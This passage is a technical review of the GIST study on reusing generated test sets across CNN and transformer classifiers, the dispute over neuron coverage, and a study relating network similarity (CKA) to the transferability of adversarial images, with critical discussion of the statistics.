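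Tambon and colleagues trained every architecture from ten seeds, so each task had 50 models. When one model was the target, they removed the other nine with the same architecture from the sources, which left 40. They did this because someone who already has a test set for the same architecture has less need of GIST, and because including those models would have made the problem easier. The sources could still include closely related architectures, such as VGG16 for a VGG19 target or DistilBERT for a BERT target. Among the CNNs, only DenseNet100bc had no closely related architecture.

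The 40 source models are ten copies each of four architectures. If the coverage values separate cleanly by architecture, a score that orders the four architectures correctly but ranks the copies within each at random would have an average tau of 0.77, because 600 of the 780 pairs consist of two different architectures. A score could get that order right by luck, since four architectures can be ordered in only 24 ways. A significance test that treats the 40 models as independent will therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

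For images, the study used two generators:

- FolFuzz is a fuzzer that steers by the classifier's loss, a measure of how badly its scores fit the correct label. Tambon and colleagues reduced the limit on how far an image may change, so the results stay very close to the originals.
- A method by Dunn and colleagues changes features inside BigGAN, a large image generator, so that it produces altered pictures. Tambon and colleagues used a ready-made BigGAN trained on CIFAR-10.

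The GIST study generated 1,000 images per model with each method. Generation started from the same inputs for every model, so the test sets differ mainly because of the models. A borrowed test set and the target model's own set therefore contain altered versions of the same starting images. Some of the overlap may come from starting images that are hard for every classifier. That would raise coverage for all pairs of models, and probably wouldn't favour similar pairs much.

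For text, the reviews in the dataset would have yielded too few tests with TFAdjusted, so Tambon and colleagues collected newer reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, written between 2014 and 2022. They labelled reviews with ratings below 2 out of 5 as negative and those with ratings above 3.5 as positive, and discarded the rest. The remaining 9,000 or so reviews gave about 400 tests per model.

The GIST study transfers test sets only within a model family, from one CNN to another or from one text transformer to another. It uses the GAN only to generate images. The study also doesn't report whether people checked that the generated inputs kept their labels. This is probably a small problem for the lightly fuzzed images, but it may be a bigger one for the GAN's images, because the GAN can change the whole object.

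### Whether the clusters are real fault types

A cluster is only useful here if its members fail for a common reason. Tambon and colleagues checked this with a method from Aghababaeyan and colleagues. They retrained the classifier on its original training data plus 85% of the failures in one cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. The original classifier gets all these inputs wrong, so accuracy starts at zero. If the cluster is a fault type, the retrained classifier should get the held-out failures right but still get most of the inputs in other clusters wrong.

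Tambon and colleagues did this for the five largest clusters of two models per generator, with three random splits for each cluster. The table gives the mean over the five clusters, with the range in brackets.

| Generator | Model | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | DenseNet100bc | 86% (74–100%) | 9% (7–10%) |
| Fuzzer | VGG19 | 66% (45–71%) | 10% (8–12%) |
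| GAN | a PreResNet | 51% (33–94%) | 7% (6–9%) |
| GAN | VGG16 | 57% (43–74%) | 9% (8–11%) |
| Text | RoBERTa | 95% (83–100%) | 33% (8–50%) |
| Text | DistilBERT | 91% (83–100%) | 40% (25–55%) |

The fuzzed images separate into clusters best. For the GAN images, retraining repaired only about half of the held-out failures, and only a third in one cluster, so the GAN clusters probably mix several causes. Tambon and colleagues point out that GAN images are harder to group because they are less like the training data and because the method changes features instead of pixels.

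The text clusters have the opposite problem. Retraining fixed nearly all the failures in the chosen cluster, but it also fixed a third or more of the failures outside it. Tambon and colleagues suspect that this is because, with only two labels, any disturbance that changes a wrong answer makes it right. Whatever the cause, it is less clear that different text clusters represent separate faults than it is for clusters of fuzzed images.

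In every row, accuracy is much higher within the cluster than outside it, so the clusters do capture something. But the check is easier to pass than it looks, for two reasons. First, all the models started from the same inputs, so a cluster can contain several altered versions of one photograph. A random split may put some of them in the retraining data and others in the held-out part, which would raise accuracy within the cluster even if its members had no common fault. Second, the last column averages over all other clusters, most of which may involve different labels, so it doesn't show whether two clusters of dogs misclassified as cats reflect one fault or two.

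### The dispute over neuron coverage

The case for neuron coverage rests on an analogy with ordinary software. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line of code they never run, so programmers measure the share of lines that their tests run. *DeepXplore* applied this idea to networks by counting neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold, and k-multisection coverage is a finer version. But a network has no separate lines, so a range of activations may still contain a fault after tests have visited it many times, and an unvisited range may contain none.

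Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) directly tested the link between neuron coverage and errors in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard attacks, which alter images to cause errors, and added a term that rewards even activation across a layer. They varied the weight of this term to produce test sets with more or less neuron coverage. They made 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, and computed the correlation between coverage and the share of images that caused an error for each combination of attack, network and threshold.

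Only 2 of the 64 combinations gave a strong positive correlation, defined as 0.7 or more, and 33 gave a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. The correlations varied between architectures. Most were between 0.5 and 0.6 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but they ranged from −0.83 to 0.20 for a DenseNet trained on the same images.

An attack optimized for coverage as well as errors will naturally be worse at causing errors. The average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% with the largest weight on it. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using coverage as a goal for a generator than against measuring it afterwards, and Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't consider coverage useless. None of GIST's generators optimizes for coverage, and Tambon and colleagues chose FolFuzz partly to avoid a fuzzer that does.

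The results of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, whose study supplied GIST's definition of a fault type, are harder to dismiss because they concern measurement. Using ordinary images from four datasets, they compared the neuron coverage of test sets with the number of fault clusters the sets revealed, and found no correlation. A measure of how varied the images are tracked the number of clusters much better. So neuron coverage doesn't track fault types, at least on ordinary images.

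More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers and still list the relation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different. A test set of only unusual cases may find many faults while covering little, and a broad set of easy cases may do the reverse.

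Kim and colleagues mainly criticised a newer measure called Neural Coverage, which sums how strongly the neurons in each layer vary together. Adding tests can lower it. Its designers avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, varying by up to 10.4% in an ImageNet experiment. Measures that count discrete sections, such as k-multisection coverage, don't have this problem. The criticism therefore supports GIST's use of k-multisection coverage to measure coverage, but not to measure faults.

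The choice of k is a further complication. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured the coverage of ordinary test images in ten networks with 5 to 54 layers. These are some of their results for k-multisection coverage on CIFAR-10:

| Network | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 11 layers | 98.3% | 95.6% | 88.3% | 68.1% |
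| VGG, 16 layers | 98.1% | 96.1% | 85.5% | 54.1% |
| ResNet, 21 layers | 99.6% | 95.6% | 82.5% | 58.3% |
| ResNet, 54 layers | 99.5% | 95.8% | 82.0% | 57.7% |

With ten sections per neuron, the images cover almost all the sections in all four networks. With 10,000, the same images leave a third to nearly half of the sections uncovered. Depth makes little difference to coverage in the ResNets, but when there are many sections per neuron, coverage is much lower in the 16-layer VGG than in the 11-layer one. Li and colleagues didn't measure failures, so their figures show only how much coverage depends on the number of sections and the network.

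GIST avoids part of this problem because it divides by what the target's own tests cover. It compares test sets on the same target with the same k, so the ranking of source models should depend less on k than the percentages do. The percentages are hard to interpret because a small k pushes any overlap towards 100% and Tambon and colleagues don't state which k they used.

GIST also counts only the sections that borrowed failures reach, so a high overlap at least requires inputs that the target gets wrong. But those failures could all have the same cause, so fault-type coverage is the better guide to whether failures carry over between architectures, even though the clusters it relies on are imperfect.

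## What GIST found: which similarity scores predicted transfer, and what selection gained

Similarity predicted only moderately well which borrowed test sets would reveal the most fault types, and the best score depended on the generator. PWCCA did best on GAN images and J-divergence on edited film reviews. On fuzzed images, PWCCA gave higher correlations than J-divergence for four of the five CNNs but failed on the fifth. Tambon and colleagues therefore advise testers to try several scores. Choosing test sets by similarity usually beat choosing them at random, though often by only a few percentage points.

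### Which scores predicted fault types

Each of the 50 models per task served as the target once, so each architecture has ten values of Kendall's tau for each similarity score, one per training seed. The table shows the lowest and highest median across the five target architectures. A positive tau means that the test sets of more similar source models tended to reveal more of the target's fault types.

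| Score | Fuzzed images | GAN images | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.22 to 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.48 | −0.03 to 0.54 |
| CKA | −0.07 to 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| Procrustes | −0.07 to 0.46 | 0.10 to 0.34 | −0.23 to 0.46 |
| Accuracy difference | 0.03 to 0.43 | −0.25 to 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.42 |
| Disagreement | −0.22 to 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| J-divergence | 0.25 to 0.50 | −0.12 to 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.63 |

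A tau of 0.5 means the score orders three quarters of the pairs of source models correctly, compared with half for guessing. A tau of 0.25 means it orders five eighths correctly. Even the best result in the table, 0.63 for J-divergence with DistilBERT as the target, leaves nearly one pair in five in the wrong order.

On fuzzed images, PWCCA's median was between 0.43 and 0.55 for DenseNet100bc, PreResNet110 and the two VGGs, but −0.22 for PreResNet20. The VGGs' tests revealed more of PreResNet20's fault types than PreResNet110's tests did, even though PreResNet110 has the same basic design as PreResNet20. PreResNet20 is the least accurate of the five CNNs on the training data, and the VGGs come next, so similar accuracy may matter more here than similar design. The accuracy difference, usually one of the weakest scores, had a tau of 0.25 for PreResNet20 on fuzzed images but −0.25 on GAN images,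 so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

The text results show a similar problem. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, and both CKA and the Procrustes distance tend to group it with BERT and DistilBERT. But the test sets that recovered the most from RoBERTa generally came from XLNet, which has a different design. With RoBERTa as the target, the median tau was only 0.03 for CKA and −0.23 for the Procrustes distance, compared with 0.50 for J-divergence.

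Similar accuracy could partly explain J-divergence's results for RoBERTa and XLNet, the two most accurate text classifiers, since the accuracy difference also had a tau of 0.31 for RoBERTa and 0.42 for XLNet. It can't explain the results for BERT and DistilBERT, where the accuracy difference had a tau of 0.17 and 0.00, but J-divergence had 0.59 and 0.63. The classifiers' probability distributions on individual reviews evidently carry information that overall accuracy does not.

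Disagreement added much less on images, where the CNNs make few mistakes on the training data. For DenseNet100bc and fuzzed images, disagreement had a tau of 0.31 and the accuracy difference had a tau of 0.29, and the test sets selected with each score recovered the same average share of fault types. The text classifiers mislabel 9% to 13% of their training data, so two equally accurate models can differ more in which examples they mislabel. This may be one reason output-based scores worked better on text, though Tambon and colleagues don't test it.

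### Results for neuron coverage

PWCCA again correlated best with the overlap in neuron coverage on GAN images, with medians of 0.30 to 0.57, and J-divergence did so on text, with medians of 0.39 to 0.55. These correlations were stronger than those for fault types on GAN images, but weaker on text. Two of the representational scores again did poorly for RoBERTa, with a tau of −0.03 for CKA and −0.35 for the Procrustes distance.

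On fuzzed images, PWCCA now worked for all five CNNs, with medians of 0.36 to 0.60. J-divergence worked for four of them, with 0.40 to 0.62, but had −0.09 for PreResNet20. The two scores thus swapped places on this target:

| Score, for PreResNet20 and fuzzed images | Fault types | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.22 | 0.36 |
| CKA | −0.07 | 0.41 |
| Procrustes | −0.07 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy difference | 0.25 | −0.36 |
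| Disagreement | −0.22 | 0.43 |
| J-divergence | 0.25 | −0.09 |

All six signs change between the two columns, although the models, images and similarity scores are the same. This is because the VGGs' tests revealed the most fault types in PreResNet20, while the tests from PreResNet110 and DenseNet100bc overlapped most with the activations that PreResNet20's own tests cover. A tester who chose a similarity score by its correlation with neuron coverage, which takes much less computation, would have picked the wrong score for finding faults in PreResNet20.

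### Forty source models are not forty observations

Tambon and colleagues report the share of each architecture's ten targets that had a statistically significant correlation. For J-divergence on text, the share was 100% for four architectures and 90% for the fifth. For PWCCA on GAN images, it ranged from 60% to 100%. But the significance tests treat the ten copies of each source architecture as independent. They do not discuss this assumption, but a rough calculation indicates how much it matters.

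Suppose again that coverage separates cleanly by architecture and that a score ranks the copies within each architecture at random. The four architectures form six pairs. Tau averages 0.77 if the score orders all six pairs correctly, about 0.51 if it orders five correctly, and about 0.26 if it orders four correctly. All three averages exceed about 0.22, the value above which tau would be significant at the usual 5% level with 40 independent source models.

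A score that ordered the architectures at random would get at least five pairs right one time in six, and at least four right three times in eight. It would also often get most pairs wrong, producing a strong negative correlation. Such a score would appear significant, in one direction or the other, about 70% of the time. The real test sets probably overlap more than assumed here, which would reduce the problem. But a significant result for one target architecture is weak evidence, and repeating it across all ten copies of that target adds little, since all ten are compared with the same four source architectures.

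Consistency across target architectures is more convincing. J-divergence had a median tau of at least 0.45 for all five text classifiers. Under the assumptions above, a random ordering would reach that level for one target one time in six, and for five independent targets about once in 7,800 tries. The targets aren't fully independent, because the J-divergence between BERT and DistilBERT is the same whichever is the target. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the text result.

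The evidence for PWCCA on GAN images is weaker. A random ordering would reach a correlation of roughly 0.25 on all five targets about once in 135 tries, and with six scores, the probability that at least one would do so by chance could be as high as one in 22. Tambon and colleagues did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons because they considered each test individually. But GIST tries several scores and keeps the best, so the chosen score's correlation is likely to be somewhat too high.

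### Borrowing a single test set

A tester doesn't need a good ranking of all 40 source models if the top-ranked one is a good choice. To check whether it is, Tambon and colleagues counted how many of the other models' test sets recovered more of the target's fault types than the most similar model's set did. On average, half of the other sets would do better than one picked at random. The table gives the range across the five target architectures.

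| Generator and score | Share of other sets that were better (median) | Fault types recovered (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer, PWCCA | 6–62% | 31–46% |
| Fuzzer, J-divergence | 5–53% | 30–46% |
| GAN, PWCCA | 0–35% | 23–35% |
| Text, J-divergence | 7–14% | 33–40% |

The most similar model's test set was usually among the best available. For PreResNet110 and GAN images, the set chosen with PWCCA was typically the best of the 40. The exception was again PreResNet20 with fuzzed images, where 62% of the other sets were better than the one chosen with PWCCA and 53% were better than the one chosen with J-divergence. Both recommended scores did slightly worse than random choice here, although Tambon and colleagues state that selection with a suitable score always beats it.

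For the same target, selecting by Procrustes distance gave a good test set, with only 11% of the other sets better, although its tau correlation was −0.07. Tau counts every pair of source models, including those a tester would never use, so a score can rank most models badly and still put a good one first. For someone who wants only one test set, the quality of the selected set is a better guide than the correlation.

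Sets chosen with an unsuitable score recovered noticeably fewer fault types. For RoBERTa, the set chosen with J-divergence recovered 36% of the fault types, while the set chosen with the Procrustes distance recovered 26%. For XLNet, the set chosen with CKA recovered 36% and the set chosen with PWCCA recovered 28%.

Even a well-chosen borrowed test set misses more than half of the fault types that the target's own tests would reveal. The share of fault types a set recovers also doesn't indicate how much activation coverage it recovers. A single borrowed set recovered up to 46% of the VGGs' fault types, the highest share for any architecture, but only 16% to 19% of their covered activations. For the two PreResNets, the sets chosen using PWCCA recovered about 45% of the activations but only 23% to 37% of the fault types.

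Tambon and colleagues also tested what happens when the most similar model isn't available. They removed up to four of the most similar models, one at a time, and averaged the results of the five choices. The share of fault types recovered usually changed little. For DenseNet100bc with fuzzed images and PWCCA, it fell from 33.9% to 33.5%. But the next most similar models may be other copies of the same architecture, so the test shows that the training seed matters little but doesn't show that a tester could do without that architecture.

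### Combining several test sets

One can recover more by running several borrowed sets. Tambon and colleagues ranked the source models by PWCCA or J-divergence and took either the most similar models overall or the most similar one of each architecture, starting with the closest. They compared both rules with 30 random selections of the same size. With four borrowed sets, the median shares of fault types recovered were:

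| Target | Most similar overall | Most similar of each architecture | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fuzzed images** | | | |
| DenseNet100bc | 71.8% | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| PreResNet110 | 71.7% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| PreResNet20 | 71.4% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| VGG19 | 82.8% | 79.7% | 78.9% |
| VGG16 | 81.1% | 77.1% | 76.9% |
| **GAN images** | | | |
| DenseNet100bc | 65.7% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| PreResNet110 | 61.9% | 57.9% | 57.4% |
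| PreResNet20 | 58.1% | 58.9% | 57.1% |
| VGG19 | 76.0% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| VGG16 | 75.7% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| **Edited reviews** | | | |
| RoBERTa | 64.9% | 73.9% | 69.1% |
| XLNet | 61.7% | 76.8% | 68.3% |
| BERT | 66.7% | 75.1% | 69.9% |
| DistilBERT | 61.4% | 76.3% | 70.1% |
| ELECTRA-small | 67.6% | 75.7% | 70.2% |

Choosing the most similar models overall usually works better for images, while choosing one model per architecture works better for text. Tambon and colleagues illustrate the likely reason with two target models. For a RoBERTa target, test sets from the same source architecture tended to reveal the same fault types, so a second XLNet set would add little to the first. For a DenseNet100bc target and GAN images, the test sets didn't group by architecture, so sets from two models with the same architecture could still reveal different faults.

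With the better rule for each generator, selection had a higher median than random choice in 43 of 45 comparisons across the five targets, three generators and selections of two, three or four sets. The two exceptions, four sets for PreResNet110 and two sets for PreResNet20, both used fuzzed images, and the differences were very small. With the worse rule, selection can do worse than random choice. When four sets of edited reviews were selected, taking the most similar models overall was worse than random for every target, by 2.6 to 8.7 percentage points.

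The benefit of choosing sets carefully also shrank as the tester borrowed more of them. With two sets, the better rule recovered an average of 4.3 points more than random choice for fuzzed images, 3.8 for GAN images and 10.6 for text. With four, the gains were 2.2, 3.3 and 6.1 points. Adding sets helped far more than choosing them well. For VGG16 and fuzzed images, two carefully chosen sets recovered 63.7% of the fault types, while four random ones recovered 76.9%.

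Mixing architectures, rather than similarity, might produce most of the 6.1-point gain on text. The selection takes one set from each of the four source architectures, so the similarity score decides only which of an architecture's ten copies to use. A random selection of four from the 40 sets includes 2.8 architectures on average, and all four only 11% of the time. The study doesn't include the fair comparison, which would be with one randomly chosen set from each architecture.

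The results for two text sets are better evidence that similarity helps. Choosing the two models that were most similar overall recovered 48.6% to 52.6% of the fault types, compared with 42.3% to 45.8% for two random sets. This rule doesn't favour a mixture of architectures, so variety is unlikely to explain its advantage.

For neuron coverage, the better rule with four sets recovered about 33% to 79%, with the lowest figures again for the VGGs. On text, selection gained at most about 3 points over random choice, and the two rules did about equally well for RoBERTa and XLNet.

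These percentages compare up to 4,000 images from four borrowed sets with the 1,000 in the target's own set. Many of the borrowed images reveal the same faults, and Tambon and colleagues suggest combining GIST with a method that removes such duplicates. They also acknowledge that a tester could simply run all the available sets. That might be the simplest solution for classifiers this small. Selection is more useful when each test takes a lot of time or computation, or when the tester wants a small set for retraining.

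### Time costs

Choosing a test set is fast once you know which similarity score to use, but finding that out is slow. Tambon and colleagues timed each step on the same modest computer. The offline time in the table is the total for extracting the activations, measuring the property and computing the correlations.

| Generator | Making one test set | Offline, fault types | Offline, neuron coverage | Choosing sets for a new model |
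|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | 2,000–8,000 s | 9,800 s | 3,100 s | 1–20 s |
| GAN | 3,000–5,000 s | 11,700 s | 3,100 s | 1–20 s |
| Text | 12,000–14,000 s | 12,800 s | 7,000 s | 1–30 s |

Clustering the failures takes most of the offline time for fault types, about 7,000 seconds for fuzzed images, while measuring neuron coverage takes about 6 seconds. The clustering ran on a CPU, and Tambon and colleagues expect a GPU version to be much faster. Among the similarity scores, the functional ones take 1 to 2 seconds per new model, and PWCCA takes up to 30.

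The offline work has to be done only once, so GIST pays off if the tester has enough new models. To find the break-even point, Tambon and colleagues defined an efficiency index:

r = share of the property recovered / (time for GIST / time to generate new tests)

An r above 1 counts as an advantage for GIST. Suppose fuzzing takes 5,000 seconds per model and four borrowed sets recover 72% of the fault types. For one new model, GIST takes just under 10,000 seconds, almost twice as long as fuzzing, so r is 0.37. For four new models, GIST still takes just under 10,000 seconds but fuzzing takes 20,000, so r is about 1.5.

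In the GIST experiments, transferring fault types became worthwhile at four new models for the fuzzer, or two if fuzzing was slow, and at two for text. For neuron coverage, transfer was already worthwhile with one fuzzed model, where the median r was about 1.3. The GAN needed more models for fault types because its clustering takes longer and it generates new images fairly quickly. With the times in the table and 62% of the fault types recovered, transfer would become worthwhile at about five models. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Tambon, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the GIST study, therefore compares times for up to five models with this generator.

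The index has two weaknesses that Tambon and colleagues don't address. It treats time and coverage as interchangeable, so recovering 10% of the fault types in a tenth of the time scores as well as recovering all of them in the full time. Someone testing a safety-critical classifier would hardly accept that trade. The index also leaves out the time needed to generate the source test sets, which would take between 22 and 89 hours for 40 fuzzing runs and about six days for 40 runs of the text generator. GIST therefore saves time mainly for someone who already has these sets or can download them.

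Reusing test sets saves the most time when the new model is much bigger than the old ones. Tambon and colleagues tried this with PreResNet1202, for which the fuzzer needed about 11 hours to make 1,000 images. Four sets from the old models recovered more than 70% of both its fault types and its covered activations. This is useful because small models are quick to test, and their test sets could then be used for a large one. But it is weak evidence for the value of similarity, because four random sets recovered about 71% to 72% of the fault types of the two smaller PreResNets. Tambon and colleagues don't give the corresponding figure for PreResNet1202.

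### How far the results extend

The experiments never pair a CNN with a transformer, so they can't show whether any of the scores predicts transfer between those families. They also can't show why PWCCA did better on GAN images and J-divergence on text, because the two tasks differ in model family, kind of input, number of labels and generator. Isolating the effect of model family would require CNNs and vision transformers trained on the same images and tested with the same generator.

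Tambon and colleagues expect their results to carry over to other datasets, models and generators, because at least one score worked reasonably well in each of their three settings. This is a reason to try GIST elsewhere, but PWCCA or J-divergence may not be the right score there. Even within one setting, a score that worked for four architectures failed on the fifth, PreResNet20.

No one seems to have independently replicated GIST. The thesis repeats the original results without new experiments. Tambon and colleagues published most of their data and models in October 2023, so other researchers could check some open points without generating new tests. They could compare selection by similarity with a random choice of one set per architecture, and count how many fault types all 40 borrowed sets reveal together.

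*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, a more recent study of transfer, looks at single failures instead of fault types. It shows that transfer can depend strongly on the generator. Images from a random search made the second model fail 16.0% of the time in one direction and 6.9% in the other, roughly half the rates for images from PROBE, the study's own search method. Both methods were tested on the same two models, so a score that compares only the models would predict the same transfer for both search methods. GIST partly avoids this problem by checking its scores separately for each generator.

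## Predicting the transfer of adversarial images among twenty CNNs from CKA

GIST compared test sets made for five CNNs. Klause and Bunzel (2025) studied a similar question about single altered images in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They measured CKA between 20 CNNs and tried to predict how often adversarial examples made for one would succeed against another. For some attacks, their predictions were within one percentage point in more than 90% of cases. But the design of the test and some odd success rates leave it unclear how much similarity contributed to that accuracy.

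Researchers usually keep the changes in an adversarial example small by limiting how far any pixel may change, for instance by 16 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. White-box attacks use the inner workings of the source model, the network on which the examples are made, while black-box attacks use only its outputs. Neither kind uses the target model, the different network on which the examples are then tried.

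### Why adversarial examples transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer using gradients. The gradient of a classifier's loss, its measure of error, has one number per pixel, which gives how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. If a small change follows the source's gradient, its effect on the target is roughly

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos(g_S, g_T)

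Here ε is the size of the change, g_S and g_T are the gradients of the source and target, and the bars stand for length. A target with a large gradient is sensitive to small changes from any source. The cosine measures how closely the two gradients align. It is 1 if the same change raises both losses fastest, and 0 if the gradients are at right angles.

The formula leaves out a factor that depends only on the source model, which is how much its loss would vary after retraining on other samples of the same kind of data. If the loss at a given input varies a lot, an adversarial example probably exploits a quirk of one training run, and other models are unlikely to share it.

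This account also explains why adversarial images can transfer better from model A to model B than from B to A. Suppose A's gradient has length 2, B's has length 6, and their cosine is 0.5. A change of size 0.1 made for A raises B's loss by about 0.3, while a change of the same size made for B raises A's loss by about 0.1. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) tested this on pairs of small CNNs that started from the same weights. Transfer was much more symmetric when the two models had gradients of similar size.

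Demontis and colleagues tested their account on two tasks, telling handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting Android malware. Their models ranged from linear classifiers to small neural networks, and they trained sources and targets on separate data. Examples transferred better between models with better-aligned gradients, and the correlation was statistically significant. Examples from simpler sources transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. Gradient size was less useful for comparing different kinds of model, since the logistic classifier with the largest gradients, for example, wasn't the most vulnerable.

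Later work on deep networks also suggests that transfer depends on the source model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that examples made on large models transfer less well than those made on small ones. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), training the source on adversarial examples makes the examples generated from it transfer better, even between CNNs and vision transformers. The source's robustness doesn't fully explain this, since *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent correlation between a source's robustness and transfer among models that all had some defence.

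CKA could at best be a proxy for gradient alignment, since both compare two models and have the same value in either direction. But CKA compares activations on unaltered inputs and doesn't measure how the loss responds to changes in those inputs. It also contains no information about the size of the target's gradient or the stability of the source's loss.

### Twenty networks and their similarity

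Klause and Bunzel used six VGGs, four ResNets, four RegNets, three DenseNets, AlexNet, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, all from torchvision, PyTorch's image library. For each pair of networks, they computed CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other, then averaged all the scores. Tambon and colleagues had compared only the last layer before the classifier head.

CKA scores for individual pairs of layers ranged from 0.02 to 0.99, but the averages for pairs of networks ranged only from 0.32 (DenseNet201 and a version of VGG11) to 0.57 (SqueezeNet and MNASNet). These averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each one includes many comparisons that mean little, such as one network's first layer with the other's last, and these probably hide some of the differences between architectures.

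To reduce this problem, Klause and Bunzel introduced the Diagonal Box Similarity (DBS), which uses only layers at similar relative depths. If the table lists both networks' layers in order, these pairs lie near the diagonal from the first layers to the last. DBS draws a box around each cell on the diagonal and averages all the cells inside the boxes, counting each cell once:

DBS = sum of the CKA scores inside the boxes / number of cells inside the boxes

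If two three-layer networks have a table of CKA scores with 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 everywhere else, the whole table averages 0.4 but the diagonal averages 0.8. Klause and Bunzel tried 19 box sizes and chose size 5 after looking at the heatmaps. With that size, DBS ranged from 0.40 to 0.75, and the VGG, ResNet and RegNet families stood out more clearly.

### No consistent correlation

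The experiment covered 14 attack settings, seven targeted and seven untargeted. For each setting and each source network, Klause and Bunzel correlated similarity with the attack's success rate on the other 19 networks, using Kendall's tau and three other measures. AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets showed some signs of a correlation, but the ResNets and RegNets showed none. No attack showed a consistent correlation across networks. DBS gave higher peak correlations than CKA but lower correlations on average.

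Even the high correlations are weak evidence. For AlexNet, some of the highest came from attacks whose success rates varied by only 7 percentage points across the other networks. Klause and Bunzel also used absolute values, so a negative correlation, where examples worked less often on more similar networks, counted the same as a positive one. With 19 target networks, about one correlation in twenty would exceed 0.46 by chance (for Pearson's coefficient), and there were 280 combinations of network and attack.

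Klause and Bunzel held the source fixed and compared targets, which also made an effect of similarity harder to find, because differences in the targets' own vulnerability could hide it. GIST instead held the target fixed and compared sources. If Demontis and colleagues are right, this is the better test of similarity, because the target's gradient is the same for every source.

### The decision tree

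Klause and Bunzel then trained a decision tree to predict the success rate. A decision tree sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the target has more than 100 layers, and predicts the average success rate of the training examples with the same answers. Its inputs for each pair of networks were their similarity score and the number of layers in each. They trained it on a random 80% of the results and evaluated it on the other 20%. The table shows how many predictions were within one percentage point of the reported success rate.

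| Attacks in the data | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71.1% | 91.4% |
| White-box | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| All | 3.6% | 8.1% |

Carlini-Wagner is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier fail. For targeted black-box attacks, the tree did much better than always guessing the average success rate, which would have been within one point about 23% of the time. For white-box attacks as a whole, the tree's squared error was larger than that of guessing the average.

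Klause and Bunzel suggest that black-box attacks may depend more on similarity because they are made without knowledge of the target network. But in a transfer test every attack is made without that knowledge, and the explanation doesn't account for Carlini-Wagner. The published figures suggest a simpler explanation, though only new tests could confirm it.

The tree's 2.9% accuracy on targeted white-box attacks doesn't show that white-box attacks are harder to predict, because the tree had no input that identified the attack. The figure corresponds to 11 correct predictions out of 380. Twenty networks form 380 ordered pairs, and a fifth of these is 76, so 380 predictions would be 76 for each of five attacks. That implies the white-box data included both versions of Carlini-Wagner, which the tree had predicted well on their own. The five attacks had average success rates of 75%, 83%, 89%,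 93% and 93%. A tree that can't tell them apart may predict something near their mean of 87%, which is more than a point away from all five.

Missing attack names mattered much less for targeted black-box attacks, because there were only two such attacks and both had an average success rate of 94%. Each pair of networks also appeared twice with the same three inputs, once per attack. When one result was in the evaluation data, the other was in the training data about 80% of the time, so the tree could often do well by repeating the training result.

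The untargeted black-box data contained only one attack, so this shortcut wasn't available, and accuracy was lower, at 73.7%. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner results fit this explanation less well, because they included two attacks but accuracy was only 71.1%. However, the two attacks' averages were about a point apart, so repeating one attack's result for the other would often have missed the one-point limit.

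Layer counts provide another shortcut, because few of the 20 networks are likely to have the same number of layers, so the count can identify a network almost as well as its name. Each target appears in 19 pairs, about 15 of them in the training data. The tree could learn that attacks on a target with a certain number of layers usually succeed, say, 95% of the time, without using similarity. The similarity score is the same in both directions, so if the tree correctly predicts that A's examples work on B more often than B's work on A, it must get that from the layer counts.

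Klause and Bunzel do not report two tests that would show what similarity adds to the predictions. One is to train a second tree on the layer counts alone. The other is to leave every pair involving one network out of training, then predict the results for that network. They meant their method for designers of new networks, who would have to make this kind of prediction.

### What the success rates measure

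The success rates themselves are also puzzling. Klause and Bunzel report these averages for examples tried on networks other than the source, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent (many small steps) | 46% (19) | 75% (12) |
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 64% (22) | 83% (7) |
| Auto conjugate gradient | 89% (6) | 89% (5) |
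| Carlini-Wagner, two versions | 92–93% (3) | 93% (3) |
| DeepFool | 92% (3) | – |
| Spatial transformation | 94% (3) | – |
| Square | – | 94% (3) |
| Boundary | – | 94% (3) |

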